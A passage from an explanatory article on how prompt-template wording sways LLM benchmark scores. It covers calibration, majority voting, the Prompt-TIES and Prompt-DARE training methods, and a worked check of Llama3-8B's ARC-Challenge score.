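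Only batch calibration made most models both steadier and more accurate. It works like the calibration by Zhao and colleagues, except it estimates the bias from real questions instead of meaningless ones. It assumes the possible answers are about equally common, and its performance dropped more than any other method's when Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the questions. Fine-tuning on varied layouts mostly raised the average. The spread didn't change significantly for six of the models and grew for one.

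Two larger models had smaller spreads to begin with, averaging 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models' spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over several templates cut their averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points with almost no change in accuracy. The vote doesn't require access to probabilities, but it multiplies the number of model calls, and the resulting score measures the model and the voting procedure together.

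Sadrieh tried to train models to be less sensitive to prompt wording. He trained four base models from the Llama and Qwen families on 48 datasets with several templates each, and tested them on 11 datasets they had not seen. When a model learns from one example in several wordings, each wording would change the model's weights slightly differently. For 57% of the weights in the smallest Llama model, at least two wordings would have changed the weight in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages all of these changes. Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, find the direction with more total support for each weight and average only the changes in that direction.

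In the two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, this roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates. Of these two, the Qwen model also became more accurate, while the Llama model lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh had trained by changing only a small set of added weights. Mixing all the templates at random in training gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but didn't reliably reduce the variance.

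Lower variance isn't always an improvement. Sadrieh compared how two versions of the small Llama model answered six difficult questions. The version trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to four of them with every template, but one of those answers was wrong. His variance measure leaves out questions that a model never gets right, so a model can reduce its reported variance by becoming consistently wrong on a question it used to get right sometimes.

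None of the training methods solved the problem of bad templates. The gap between the best and worst templates' scores remained between 34% and 57% of the average score, depending on the model. Evaluators still have to measure the range of scores across templates, even for a model trained on many wordings.

### Reading someone else's score

A reader can start from a published score and work back through the same decisions. The table shows this for Llama3-8B's score of 78.6% on ARC-Challenge, taken from Meta's Llama 3 model card.

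| What to check | Llama3-8B's 78.6% |
|---|---|
| Claim | The base model picks the right option on nearly four in five of these science questions |
| Questions | With all 1,172 test questions, the sampling interval is ±2.3 points |
| Format | Lettered options, according to Gu and colleagues |
| Few-shot examples | 25, but the number alone doesn't identify them or their order |
| Reading the answer | No length normalisation. If the model wrote its letters, readers also need the parse rate |
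| Templates | A single score, so no range |
| Repetition by others | OLMES got 79.3% with five examples and its own template |
| Comparable scores | Llama2-13B's 67.6% on the same card, but not its 59.4% on the Hugging Face leaderboard |

The 11-point lead over Llama2-13B is about three times the margin of sampling error for the difference, even without pairing the results by question. OLMES found a 12-point lead with a different template, so the order of these two models is fairly secure. Confirming a 2-point lead over another model on the same card would require paired results and more templates. The score is also weak evidence of how well the model would answer a user's science question without answer options or 25 solved examples.
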